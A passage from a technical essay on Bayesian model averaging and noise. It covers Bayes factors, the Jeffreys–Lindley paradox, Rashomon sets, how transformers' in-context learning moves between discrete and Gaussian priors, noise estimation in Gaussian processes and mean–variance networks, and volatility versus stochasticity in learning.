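A forecaster could instead select the prior with the highest weight and discard the others. Mattei (2019) reviews both approaches in *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* and reports that averaging generally predicts better. Selection also understates the uncertainty because it ignores the forecaster's uncertainty about which prior is right. By the law of total variance, the epistemic variance is the average of the variances under the separate priors plus the variance of their predicted means, and selection omits the second term.

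The weights only compare the candidates with each other. As Mattei warns, a weight close to 1 may mean only that the other candidates are worse.

### Two possible lengths

Suppose one factory makes rods of exactly 100 mm and another makes rods of exactly 101 mm. The 100 mm rods are 1,000 times as common, but the rod being measured is 101 mm long. How many readings will it take to overturn the prior odds?

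Let Δ be the distance between the two hypotheses, here 1 mm. A reading y changes the log odds in favour of the longer length by

[(y − 100)² − (y − 101)²] / (2σ²).

Since the readings average 101, the first square exceeds the second by Δ² on average, and each reading adds Δ²/(2σ²) to the log odds. Overturning prior odds of R to 1 requires a total of ln R, which takes about

n = 2σ² ln(R) / Δ²

readings. With R = 1,000, that is 14 readings at σ = 1 mm and about 1,380 at σ = 10 mm. These are averages, and individual runs vary a good deal. For a 95% chance that the odds have turned, the person needs 33 readings at the lower noise level and about 3,260 at the higher.

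In this formula, the number of readings is proportional to the logarithm of the prior odds and to the square of σ. Making the long rods a million times rarer than the short ones, instead of a thousand times, only doubles the number of readings, while making the instrument ten times noisier multiplies it by 100.

The predicted mean stays close to the wrong length, 100 mm, until the odds favor the true length, 101 mm. After 100 readings at σ = 10 mm, the odds against the true length are typically still about 600 to 1, and the predicted mean is within 0.002 mm of 100 mm. After 100 readings at σ = 1 mm, the predicted mean is practically certain to be 101 mm.

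### The penalty for spread-out predictions

More often, one prior is precise and the other is vague. The statistician Harold Jeffreys began developing this kind of comparison with Dorothy Wrinch in 1919 and considered it his most important contribution to the subject. In an interview that Mattei quotes, Jeffreys described it as "putting half the probability into a constant being 0" and spreading the other half over a range of values.

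For example, let the simple prior be θ = 0 and the flexible prior be a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. They start at even odds, and ten readings average 0.5. Write s for σ²/n, the variance of the error in that average. Under the simple prior, the average of the readings is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance s. Under the flexible prior its variance is 1 + s, because θ itself can vary. The log of the Bayes factor in favour of the flexible prior is therefore

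ȳ² / [2s(1 + s)] − ½ ln(1 + 1/s).

The first term is a gain from fit, because the flexible prior makes averages far from zero less surprising. The second is a penalty for spread, because that prior covers a wider range of averages and so gives those near zero a lower probability.

| σ² | Gain from fit (nats) | Penalty for spread (nats) | Probability of the flexible prior | Predicted mean under the flexible prior | Predicted mean after averaging |
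|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 124.9 | 3.45 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 1.14 | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.455 | 0.220 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.357 | 0.143 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.045 | 0.022 |

As the noise variance σ² grows, the probability of the flexible prior falls to a low of 0.398 at about σ² = 3.1, then rises again. At σ² = 0.01, an average of 0.5 is 16 standard errors from zero, which practically rules out θ = 0. At σ² = 4, it is only 0.8 standard errors from zero, which is unremarkable if θ = 0. The simple prior gives that average more probability than the flexible prior does, because the flexible prior spreads its probability over averages as far out as about ±2.3.

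At σ² = 100, the average has a standard deviation of 3.2 under the simple prior and 3.3 under the flexible one. The two distributions are almost the same, so any value of the average would give little evidence about which prior is right. The odds therefore return almost to their starting value, whatever it was.

The penalty equals the total mutual information between θ and the ten readings. This is the expected extra log loss from having to learn θ, and it shrinks as noise rises.

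Mattei distinguishes two forms of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. The first is the choice to give simpler models higher prior odds, which Jeffreys and Wrinch called the simplicity postulate. The second is the penalty in the marginal likelihood, which arises even when the prior odds are equal. Extreme noise removes this penalty but does not weaken the preference set by the prior odds.

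The table exaggerates the dip because it holds the average at 0.5 while the noise increases. If θ is 0.5 and the readings vary from one dataset to the next, the expected log Bayes factor for the flexible prior is 0.39 nats at σ² = 1 and −0.05 nats at σ² = 4. At moderate noise, the evidence still favors the false simple prior on average, but only slightly.

Averaging also changes the width of the forecast. At σ² = 1, the epistemic variance is 0.096, of which 0.044 comes from uncertainty about θ under the flexible prior and 0.052 from the difference between the two priors' predictions. A forecaster who used only the more probable prior, which fixes θ = 0, would report no epistemic uncertainty.

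The penalty depends on the width of the flexible prior. At σ² = 1, raising that prior's standard deviation from 1 to 10 moves its predicted mean only from 0.455 to 0.500, but lowers its probability from 0.48 to 0.10. At a standard deviation of 100, its probability is 0.01. A forecaster with a single prior can safely make it vague when the data are good, but when several priors are compared, making one vaguer lowers its probability. The extreme case is the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, in which a sufficiently diffuse prior loses to the simple one whatever the data.

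Mattei illustrates the paradox with a single observation whose noise variance is 1. The simple prior wins whenever the observation lies within √[(1 + 1/τ²) ln(1 + τ²)] of zero, a range that grows without limit as τ increases. (The formula in the review omits the square root and has the first factor upside down, but the conclusion about the limit is correct.)

For linear regression, the review also gives a rough rule that averaging should reduce the mean squared error by (2σ²/n) ln(1/p) compared with selection, where p is the posterior probability of the best model. The rule gave decent estimates on 19 of 20 datasets. But it can't hold at every noise level, because in the last row of the table it gives a reduction of about 13, although the two predicted means differ by only 0.045.

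### When the choice stops mattering

High noise makes it hard to tell from the data which prior is right, but it can also bring the priors' predictions closer together. Suppose one prior allows only θ = 1 and θ = −1, with equal probability, and the other is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose also that n = 10 readings with noise variance σ² have an average of ȳ = 0.4. The predicted mean is tanh(nȳ/σ²) under the first prior and nȳ/(n + σ²) under the second.

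| σ² | Predicted mean if θ is 1 or −1 | Predicted mean under the Gaussian prior | Probability of the two-point prior | Predicted mean after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.396 | less than 0.000001 | 0.396 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.364 | 0.23 | 0.508 |
| 10 | 0.380 | 0.200 | 0.47 | 0.285 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.50 | 0.004 |

The choice of prior matters in the middle two rows, where the predictions differ and the data don't clearly favour either prior. In the first row, the predictions differ sharply, but the data clearly favour one prior. In the last row, the data don't help to choose between the priors, but the choice makes no practical difference to a forecaster who needs only the predicted mean.

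The agreement in the last row depends on a feature that these two priors share. When noise is high, the posterior mean under any well-behaved prior with mean μ0 and variance τ² is approximately

μ0 + nτ²(ȳ − μ0)/σ².

Nothing else about the prior's shape enters the formula. Both priors here have mean 0 and variance 1, so their predicted means converge as the noise grows. If their means had differed, more noise would have made the choice of prior matter more. With Gaussian priors centred on 0 and 3, each with variance 1, the predicted means at σ² = 1,000 are 0.004 and 2.97, and the data hardly change the odds between the priors. The two factories are an example of this.

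Even priors with the same mean and variance can give different answers for other forecasts. At σ² = 1,000, the average of a million new readings has a noise standard deviation of only 0.03. That average will almost certainly be close to 1 or −1 under the two-point prior, while values near 0 are the most likely under the Gaussian prior.

### Noise and simpler models without a prior

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) also linked noise to simplicity in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, but without priors or marginal likelihoods. They wanted to explain why simple models often predict as well as complex ones on data about people, such as medical or criminal records.

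Their central concept is the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose training error is within a small margin of the lowest achievable. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models under consideration that belong to this set. They argue that if the ratio is large, at least one of the good models is likely to be simple. Their argument that noise leads to a large ratio has four steps.

If loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, a classifier that errs on 10% of cases has a loss variance of 0.09. Flipping a random 20% of the labels raises its error rate to 26% and its loss variance to 0.19. Semenova and colleagues prove that uniform label noise increases the variance as long as fewer than half the labels flip. They prove similar results for noise that depends on the input and for labeling mistakes near the boundary between classes.

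Higher variance then weakens a guarantee about new data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model that is truly close to the best has a true error that exceeds its training error by at most

(2/3n) ln(N/δ) + √[(2v/n) ln(N/δ)],

where N is the number of such models, v is their largest loss variance and n is the number of data points. With 1,000 data points, a million models and δ = 0.05, raising v from 0.09 to 0.19 raises this limit from 6.6 to 9.2 percentage points. A weaker guarantee doesn't prove that the gap itself grows. But on four real datasets, the gap between training and held-out accuracy did grow as Semenova and colleagues added label noise to decision trees of fixed depth.

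In the third step, an analyst notices the gap through cross-validation and chooses a simpler class of models. The researchers simulated this by using cross-validation to select the depth of a decision tree, and the selected trees were shallower when there was more noise. They also selected fewer trees for boosted models, which combine many small trees, as the noise increased.

The last step is that simpler classes have larger Rashomon ratios. Semenova and colleagues prove this for decision trees under two main assumptions. In every good tree, correct cases must outnumber incorrect ones in each leaf by a set margin, and the data must include enough features that are useless on their own. They also computed the ratios directly for trees of depth 1 to 7 on 14 datasets. They computed a similar ratio for linear models with one to four features on six datasets, counting distinct patterns of predictions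 instead of models. Both ratios fell as the models became more complex.

Noise can also affect the set of good models without the analyst's involvement. On 12 datasets, the researchers flipped up to 25% of the labels, repeating this 25 times at each noise level, and listed all the good decision trees of depth 4. On average, the number of good trees rose with noise. The trees' predictions also differed more from one another on most of the datasets, though not on two that were probably noisy to begin with.

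Semenova and colleagues prove that an upper limit on the disagreement between good models rises with label noise, but they prove no lower limit and acknowledge that most of their support comes from experiments. Their classification results use a loss that counts errors. Under a loss that heavily penalizes confident mistakes, a single outlier could determine which models count as good, however noisy the rest of the data. They also prove that the Rashomon ratio rises with noise in ridge regression, but in that result the noise is in the inputs, where it acts like an extra penalty on the coefficients.

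The Bayesian calculation supports part of this argument. More noise enlarges the Rashomon set and widens the posterior, so in both accounts more hypotheses remain compatible with the data. However, the simple prior's advantage in the Bayesian calculation peaked at moderate noise and had almost vanished at σ² = 100, so more noise does not keep strengthening the evidence for simplicity. A Bayesian also has less need to switch models, because the ridge penalty σ²/τ² rises with the assumed noise level even when the prior stays the same. Semenova's analyst makes a similar adjustment by hand.

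Riha, Lindgren and colleagues (2026), in *To select or not to select*, argue that selecting a simpler model is often unnecessary and sometimes harmful, and that much of the apparent benefit of selection comes from badly chosen priors. If p uncorrelated inputs each have variance 1, and their coefficients have independent Gaussian priors with variance 1, then the prior variance of the signal is p. With a noise variance of 1, this prior implies that the signal accounts for about half of the variance in the outcome when there is one input, and about 99% when there are 100. The larger model's prior therefore implies that the data are almost free of noise, so the model will fit noise as if it were signal.

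Riha and colleagues recommend "predictively consistent" priors, which keep the implied variance of the signal stable as a model grows. In this example, each of the 100 coefficients would get a variance of 0.01, and the ridge penalty would rise from 1 to 100. In their experiments with linear, logistic and nonlinear models, large models with such priors typically predicted at least as well as the selected simpler models, and any losses were usually negligible.

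This is consistent with the argument about Rashomon sets, which concerns whether a good simple model exists. An analyst who needs a model that people can inspect may still want the simple one. But noisy data alone are a poor reason to expect a simple model to predict better than a complex one with a sensible prior.

### Transformers between two priors

Transformers can be used to test which prior a learner uses when nobody specifies one. During in-context learning, a trained transformer receives a few examples of a new problem in its input and predicts the next answer without changing its weights. To predict well, it needs something equivalent to a prior over problems, which it can acquire only from training.

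Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on linear regression problems. They drew a fixed set of M tasks, each a vector of eight coefficients, from a Gaussian with variance 1 in each direction. Every training sequence contained 16 examples from one task, with a noise variance of 0.25. The transformer predicted each outcome from the examples before it.

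Two Bayesian predictors are natural standards of comparison. The first uses a discrete prior that gives equal probability to each of the M tasks in the training set. It averages those tasks, weighting each by exp(−S/(2σ²)), where S is the task's sum of squared errors on the examples so far. The second uses the continuous Gaussian prior from which the tasks were drawn, which makes it ridge regression with penalty σ². The first predictor is optimal for tasks from the training set, and the second for new ones.

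With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer performed almost exactly like the discrete predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved toward ridge regression. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, training on more sequences per task brought the transformer closer to the discrete predictor. Above the threshold, more training brought it closer to ridge regression, even though the discrete predictor would still have achieved a lower training loss.

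Imprecise memory of the training tasks does not fully explain this result. Raventós and colleagues blurred the discrete prior by replacing each point with a small Gaussian, and chose the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. With 8,192 or more training tasks, the transformer still did better than the predictor using this blurred prior. They called its behaviour "non-Bayesian" because it departed from the optimal predictor for the training distribution.

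Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, interpret the same shift as Bayesian at a higher level. They call the discrete predictor "memorizing" and the continuous one "generalizing", and model the transformer's output as a weighted average of the two. After N training steps on D tasks, the log odds in favour of the memorizing predictor are

γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK.

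Here ΔL is the memorizing predictor's advantage in average loss on the training tasks, and ΔK is a penalty for its greater complexity. The researchers estimated each predictor's complexity by compressing its code and the data it has to store. The memorizing predictor must store every task, so its complexity grows with D. The constants α, γ and β are fitted, and β is an exponent on the complexities.

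They trained transformers on three kinds of problem: estimating the mix of balls in an urn, linear regression, and classification. The number of tasks ranged from 4 to 4,096. Across 72 combinations of settings, the formula's predictions closely matched the transformers' outputs, with a mean R² of 0.97 for regression, a mean agreement of 0.92 for classification and a mean rank correlation of 0.97 for urns.

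The formula also explains why some transformers generalize early in training and memorize later. At first, the complexity penalty favours the generalizing predictor. As training continues, the memorizing predictor's loss advantage accumulates until it outweighs the penalty. The switch takes disproportionately longer with more tasks. In the urn problem, Wurgaft and colleagues trained for 2 million steps with 256 urns and 10 million with 512, compared with 100,000 steps in most of their experiments.

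The two groups disagree about what happens with many tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues report that transformers keep drifting slowly toward memorizing even then, and they present this as refuting the earlier threshold. Raventós and colleagues had tested for such a drift by training small transformers four times as long, and the threshold did not move. A slow enough drift could have escaped that test. But the drift that Wurgaft and colleagues highlight is in the urn problem, so it doesn't settle what happens in regression. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) suggests there may be more than one transition, and attributes one to a "kinetic competition" during training and another to the capacity of the part of the network that recognises tasks.

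Of the two forms of Occam's razor, the complexity penalty in this formula is the one that belongs to the prior odds. It describes a bias in how networks learn and doesn't come from averaging over a parameter. The weights on the two predictors depend only on training, whereas in an exact Bayesian mixture they would also depend on the examples in the input.

### What the transformer experiments leave open about noise

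These experiments are about the number of tasks and the length of training, and neither group varied the noise level by itself. Raventós and colleagues changed it only to keep the signal-to-noise ratio fixed as they raised the number of coefficients from 8 to 32. The noise variance rose from 0.25 to 1, while the threshold rose from roughly 16,000 tasks to roughly 65,000. (Their appendix labels the noise levels as variances, but the values it lists are standard deviations.) Wurgaft and colleagues varied context length, dimension and network width, but don't report varying the noise.

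Both sets of regression predictors contain σ², so theory suggests roughly how more noise would affect them. In the main experiment by Raventós and colleagues, the signal accounted for 97% of the variance in the outcomes. The 15 examples before the last prediction can supply at most 16.4 nats of information about the task, and identifying one task among 16,384 takes 9.7 nats. With 100 times the noise variance, the same examples would supply at most 1.9 nats, enough to distinguish only about six or seven equally likely tasks. The discrete and continuous priors would give much more similar predictions, as the two-point and Gaussian priors did at high noise.

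Extreme noise would make the two predictors more alike and so shrink the loss advantage ΔL in the formula from Wurgaft and colleagues. The memorizing predictor would then take longer to become favoured. They make the same point about large numbers of tasks, which also make the predictors more alike, and note that the time needed could approach infinity. If the other terms stayed the same, extreme noise would keep the odds near their starting value, which favours the generalizing predictor, but the choice between the two would also matter less. Neither effect of noise has been tested.

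*Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) flips between 0% and 40% of the example labels in a classification problem and scores the transformer on clean labels. It does this to find out when the transformer can reproduce wrong labels in its input and still classify new cases correctly, but the same range of noise would be wide enough to test which prior governs the prediction. Suppose two candidate tasks disagree about every label, and the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 against the true one. Overturning those odds takes about three examples when 5% of the labels are wrong, and about 85 when 40% are.

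## When the noise level has to be learned from the data

So far the person measuring the rod has known σ² from the instrument's manual. Without a manual, they have to learn the noise level from the same readings they use to estimate the length.

### A prior on the noise level

The normal–inverse-gamma model puts a prior on both unknowns and still gives exact formulas. Its prior for σ² is an inverse-gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to (σ²)^(−α−1) exp(−β/σ²) and whose mean is β/(α − 1) if α is above 1. For any given σ², the prior for θ is Gaussian with mean μ0 and variance σ²/κ, so it is worth κ observations. After n readings with average ȳ, the posterior has the same form, with

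κₙ = κ + n

μₙ = (κμ0 + nȳ) / (κ + n)

αₙ = α + n/2

βₙ = β + ½ Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)² + κn(ȳ − μ0)² / [2(κ + n)].

The first sum in βₙ measures how much the readings differ from one another, and the last term measures how far their average is from the prior mean.

To predict the next reading, the person averages over the possible noise levels, weighted by their posterior probability. The result is a Student-t distribution with centre μₙ, 2αₙ degrees of freedom and squared scale βₙ(κₙ + 1)/(αₙκₙ). It is bell-shaped like a Gaussian but has heavier tails, because the average includes high noise levels, which make distant readings much more likely. As the degrees of freedom grow, the distribution approaches a Gaussian.

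Suppose μ0 is 100 mm, κ is 1, α is 1.5 and β is 2, so the expected noise variance is 4 mm². Suppose also that the readings always average 100 mm, with a mean squared distance of 4 mm² from that average. The expected noise variance then stays at 4 mm², and only the person's confidence in it changes.

| Readings | Degrees of freedom | Aleatoric variance (mm²) | Epistemic variance (mm²) | Chance that the next reading is over 3 standard deviations from the centre | Mutual information from θ (nats) | Mutual information from σ² (nats) |
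|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1.4% | 0.347 | 0.170 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 1.33 | 1.2% | 0.144 | 0.102 |
| 10 | 13 | 4 | 0.36 | 0.62% | 0.044 | 0.039 |
| 100 | 103 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.31% | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The chance in the fifth column would be 0.27% for a Gaussian. It is five times that for the forecast before any readings, and the forecast after 100 readings is nearly Gaussian.

The exact formulas depend on setting the prior variance of θ to σ²/κ. This variance rises with the noise level, and the prior weight κ/(κ + n) no longer depends on the noise. In the earlier model, the prior variance τ² was fixed, so a noisier instrument gave the prior more weight. A fixed τ² is more sensible if the person's knowledge of the rod has nothing to do with the instrument, but it requires numerical methods when σ² is unknown.

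Another odd effect of linking the two variances is that the model treats part of the gap between the readings' average and the prior mean as noise. If the ten readings in the table had the same spread but averaged 110 mm, the expected noise variance would be 12.3 mm² instead of 4.

### Where doubt about the noise level is counted

In the variance split, the aleatoric part is the expected value of σ², and the epistemic part is the variance of θ. The epistemic part does not include uncertainty about σ², so someone who knew the rod's length exactly but had only the prior above for σ² would report an epistemic variance of zero.

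That person's mutual information would be 0.170 nats, since learning σ² would improve their forecast. The two splits differ because they correspond to different losses. Learning σ² wouldn't change the best guess under squared error, but under log loss the forecaster would use it to decide how wide a distribution to state.

The last two columns of the table come from splitting the mutual information in two:

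I(θ, σ²; y) = I(σ²; y) + I(θ; y | σ²).

The second term is ½ ln(1 + 1/κₙ), the same formula as when σ² is known, except that κₙ doesn't depend on the noise level. After ten readings, uncertainty about σ² accounts for almost half of the mutual information. With many readings, each term is close to 1/(2n), which agrees with the earlier rule of d/(2n) for d parameters.

This matters to someone setting a safety margin, because the chance of an extreme reading depends heavily on σ², but a forecaster who needs only a best guess can ignore it. The simplest remedy is to report the uncertainty about σ² separately. In the example, the posterior standard deviation of σ² is 1.9 mm² after ten readings and 0.6 mm² after 100.

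### A wavy function or a noisy one

A rod has one length, so any scatter among measurements of its length must be noise. If the expected outcome varies with an input, the scatter might instead come from the shape of the function that relates the two.

Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, illustrate this with a few points and a Gaussian process whose noise level and length scale are both unknown. The length scale is the distance over which the function's values stay strongly correlated. The marginal likelihood has two peaks. One has a short length scale and low noise, and its curve bends to pass close to the points, while the other has a long length scale and high noise, and its curve follows only a slow trend. In his slides *Model Selection for Gaussian Processes*, Williams (2006) calls such peaks "different interpretations of the data". The scikit-learn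 documentation page *Gaussian Processes* has a similar example, in which the low-noise peak is higher.

In an extreme case, the data cannot distinguish the two interpretations, so the priors have to decide between them. Suppose the inputs are so far apart that a wavy function would have independent values at them. In the first interpretation, the function's values have variance 0.99 and the noise has variance 0.01. In the second, the function is flat at zero and the noise has variance 1. Under both interpretations, the readings are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. Any dataset with one reading per input therefore has the same probability under both, and more such readings would not change the odds.

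The two interpretations still make very different forecasts. If the reading at some input was 1.5, the wavy interpretation predicts a second reading there of about 1.49, with a standard deviation of 0.14. The noisy one predicts 0, with a standard deviation of 1. At even odds, the combined forecast has a mean of 0.74, an aleatoric variance of 0.51 and an epistemic variance of 0.56. At prior odds of nine to one in favour of noise, the mean is 0.15.

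In most real datasets, some inputs are close enough together for the data to help. If the function has prior variance τ² and its values at two inputs have correlation ρ, the difference between the two readings has variance

2σ² + 2τ²(1 − ρ).

More noise raises the first term, and a shorter length scale raises the second by lowering ρ. Readings at many distances can separate the two, because ρ changes with distance and σ² does not. A few readings separate them poorly, and the priors on the length scale and the noise level multiply the odds between the peaks just as prior odds multiply a Bayes factor. An engineer who knows that the sensor is accurate to 0.1 should put little prior probability near the high-noise peak, even if that peak is the higher one.

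Many analysts skip these priors and choose the settings that maximize the marginal likelihood. The search may then stop at either peak, depending on where it starts. An exercise in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) has readers find both peaks this way. *Sparse Gaussian Process Hyperparameters* (2022) reports that there may be no clear maximum when noise is high or data are sparse, and that using only the single best settings understates the uncertainty of predictions. The alternative is to average over the settings, as in the even-odds forecast above.

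### Measuring twice at the same input

Repeated measurements settle the matter without any assumption about smoothness. Two readings at the same input share the same function value f, so their difference is

(f + e₁) − (f + e₂) = e₁ − e₂,

and if the errors are independent it has variance 2σ². Half the squared difference, averaged over m pairs, estimates σ² with a relative standard error of √(2/m). Fifty pairs give the noise variance to within about 20%, and 200 give it to within about 10%.

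A single repeat can be enough to choose between two very different interpretations. In the extreme case above, if a second reading at the input where the first was 1.5 gave 1.4, the odds would move 16 to 1 in favour of the wavy function. A second reading of −0.5 would practically rule that function out.

Repeats can't detect an error that both readings share, such as the fixed offset in the earlier example, which cancels when one reading is subtracted from the other. If the noise varies with the input, the analyst also needs repeats in each region, and every repeat uses a measurement that could have been taken at a new input.

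### Networks that predict their own noise

In mean–variance regression, a model learns the expected outcome and the noise variance at every input, usually with a neural network for each. For a point with error r and predicted variance v, the training loss is, apart from a constant,

½ (r²/v + ln v).

The loss for a single point is smallest at v = r², where it equals ½ + ln|r|. That is −1.8 for an error of 0.1 and −6.4 for an error of 0.001. A flexible network can pass exactly through a point, and the loss then falls without limit as v shrinks to zero. Training therefore favors a model that fits the noise and predicts a noise variance near zero. The usual remedy is to penalize large weights in the network for the mean, but this can cause the opposite failure, in which the predicted mean goes flat and the second network's predicted noise accounts for all the variation.

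*On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) examines how the strength of such penalties determines which of these outcomes occurs. One number sets the balance between fitting the data and keeping both functions smooth, and another sets how the smoothness penalty is shared between the mean and the noise. The paper then analyses an idealized version in which smooth functions replace the networks. This version has no solution without penalties, and its loss still has no lower limit when only one function is penalized, so both functions need a penalty.

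These proofs concern a single observed dataset that the mean function can fit exactly. Wong-Toi and colleagues note that the loss would not collapse this way if it were averaged over the true distribution of outcomes at each input. Taking many readings at each input would have much the same effect, since a curve can pass through only one value there.

In experiments on simulated and real data, the fits switched sharply between the two failures as the penalties changed, with a fairly narrow region of good fits between them. At some settings, networks that differed only in their random starting weights ended up on opposite sides, some overfitting the data and others underfitting. The penalties have a Bayesian reading as priors on the smoothness of the mean and of the noise, so the priors are again choosing between signal and noise. (The variance split that Wong-Toi and colleagues derive for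 this model also counts doubt about the noise function as aleatoric.)

Their analysis suggests that a search along one diagonal line through the two settings should always cross the good region, which greatly reduces the computing needed. They compared the models found this way with β-NLL, a reweighted version of the same loss, on six datasets. The new method predicted the mean better on three, equally well on one and worse on two. Its noise estimates were better on five. On the Housing data, its mean squared error was 1.22, against 0.32 for β-NLL. The outcomes were standardized, so always guessing the average would give an error of about 1. The search had therefore probably settled on a fit that treated nearly all the variation in them as noise.

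### Misfit reported as noise

The straight line fitted to a parabola earlier had an inflated noise estimate because no line could follow the curve. Flexible models can make the same mistake when they have too few data to learn a complicated shape. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Why machine learning models fail to fully capture epistemic uncertainty*, trace this to a term missing from the usual split. Over repeated datasets, the expected squared error of a prediction is

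σ² + variance of the prediction + bias²,

where the bias is the distance between the average prediction and the true expected outcome. The variance has two sources, the particular dataset and the randomness of training. The law of total variance has no term for bias.

Jiménez and colleagues tested eight methods on the function sin(1/[5(x + 0.16)³]), with a noise standard deviation of x². Between x = 0 and x = 0.2, the function oscillates about seven times and the noise standard deviation is at most 0.04. Near x = 1, the function is almost flat and the noise standard deviation is close to 1. Only about 7% of inputs are below 0.2, which is three or four points in a dataset of 50 and about 36 in one of 500.

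On the left, the models fitted a smooth curve through the oscillations and treated the errors as noise. A flat line through a sine wave has a root-mean-square error of 0.71, so such a model may estimate the noise standard deviation to be at least 18 times its true value. A few pairs of repeated readings there would reveal the mistake, because the two readings in each pair would typically differ by less than 0.06.

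The table gives averages over the whole range for five of the methods. The epistemic estimate is a variance, and the bias and the error in the noise estimate are distances.

| Method | Data points | Bias | Epistemic estimate | Error in the estimated noise standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 100 | 0.147 | 0.007 | 0.235 |
| Deep ensemble | 500 | 0.100 | 0.004 | 0.122 |
| Gaussian process | 100 | 0.194 | 0.008 | 0.308 |
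| Gaussian process | 500 | 0.172 | 0.008 | 0.152 |
| Laplace approximation | 100 | 0.133 | 4.211 | 0.800 |
| Laplace approximation | 500 | 0.115 | 0.487 | 0.187 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 100 | 0.179 | 2.131 | 7.870 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 500 | 0.129 | 0.378 | 1.936 |
| Deep evidential regression | 100 | 0.269 | 0.003 | 0.751 |
| Deep evidential regression | 500 | 0.168 | 0.013 | 0.967 |

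A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. With 500 points, the square of its average bias is 0.010, more than twice its epistemic estimate. Jiménez and colleagues point out that the networks differ only through the randomness of training, so the ensemble doesn't directly measure how much another dataset would have changed the prediction. The Laplace approximation and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, two ways of approximating a Bayesian posterior over the network's weights, gave far more cautious epistemic estimates, but their noise estimates were poor with 100 points.

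Deep evidential regression trains a single network to output the four parameters of a normal–inverse-gamma distribution at each input. Its noise estimates got worse with more data. A network that outputs these parameters hasn't necessarily computed them by the update rules above, which would make αₙ and κₙ grow with the number of observations. (The formula for its epistemic part in the paper has α − 1 in the numerator instead of the denominator.)

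With 500 points, the noise estimates on the right had mostly improved. On the left, the misfit remained even though the epistemic estimates fell. Jiménez and colleagues therefore reject the common advice to trust an aleatoric estimate once the epistemic estimate is low. All their evidence comes from one deliberately difficult function, but one counterexample is enough to refute a general rule. The error is mainly in how the uncertainty is labelled. A forecaster who can't follow the oscillations should give a wide forecast on the left, and will still do so after mistaking the misfit for noise. But calling it noise wrongly suggests that more data on the left wouldn't help.

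### Random scatter or real change

If the quantity being measured can change over time, a surprising reading may be noise or the first sign of a change. Animals and people face this problem whenever they learn what to expect from a cue. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity* *and volatility*, start from the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving quantity. The hidden value takes a random step with variance v between readings (the volatility), and each reading has a noise variance s (the stochasticity). If the learner's estimate has variance w, they should move it toward the new reading by a fraction

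learning rate = (w + v) / (w + v + s)

of the gap between the two. When v is zero, this is the weight that a single reading of the rod received. Volatility raises the learning rate, because old readings go out of date, and noise lowers it. The table shows where the learning rate settles, for a learner who knows both variances, at the values that Piray and Daw used in their simulations.

| | Noise variance 1 | Noise variance 3 |
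|---|---|---|
| Volatility 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Volatility 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

A learner who doesn't know the variances v and s can easily confuse them, since both make readings harder to predict. Two successive readings differ with variance v + 2s. This is 2.5 both when v = 0.5 and s = 1 and when v = 1.5 and s = 0.5, but the right learning rates are 0.50 and 0.79. The learner can tell the two cases apart by comparing readings further apart in time. Readings k steps apart differ with variance kv + 2s, which over ten steps is 7 in the first case and 16 in the second. The 2s is the same quantity that repeated measurements reveal, but here the learner has to extract it from readings of a moving target. Piray and Daw describe this distinction in terms of autocorrelation, the correlation between successive outcomes, which volatility raises and noise lowers.

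Their model infers both variances at once, and they simulated versions that infer only one. A learner that treats the noise as fixed interprets extra noise as change and raises its learning rate when it should lower it. A learner that treats the volatility as fixed makes the opposite mistake.

The full model accounts for two findings in animals that had seemed to conflict. Rats that expected a moderate shock after a tone learned faster about a stronger shock if the tone had just sounded a few times without any shock. But animals that receive a reward after only half of the cues are slower to stop expecting it when the rewards end. The missing shocks abruptly broke a stable pattern, which suggests change, while the rewards were unpredictable all along, which suggests noise.

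Many earlier experiments with people used all-or-nothing rewards. The mean of such a reward fixes its variance, as with a coin flip, so these experiments couldn't vary noise separately from volatility. Two large experiments in *Computational processes of simultaneous learning of stochasticity* (2024) varied them separately, and participants adjusted their learning rates in the right direction for each. Pulcu and Browning, however, found in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* that people systematically mistake noise for volatility.

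Differences between individuals may explain part of this conflict. Fang and Piray (2026), in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, had 2,532 people position a bucket to catch bags of coins dropped by a hidden bird. The bird's movements created volatility, and gusts of wind added noise. On average, participants learned faster when the bird moved more and slower when the wind was stronger. But 349 of them learned faster in stronger wind, as if the bird had moved, and 315 learned more slowly when the bird moved more. Another 526 clearly responded correctly to both, and the remaining 1,342 fit none of these three groups. The groups depend on cut-offs applied to noisy estimates of each person's learning rate, so some of the apparent reversals could be estimation error.

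## When the assumed noise level is wrong

A person who takes σ from the manual never revises it, so an error in the manual affects every forecast. Suppose the instrument's true noise standard deviation is 1 but the manual gives 3, and the prior variance of the rod's length is 1. The table compares forecasts made with each value of σ. The fifth column is the actual squared error of the length estimate, averaged over rods drawn from the prior.

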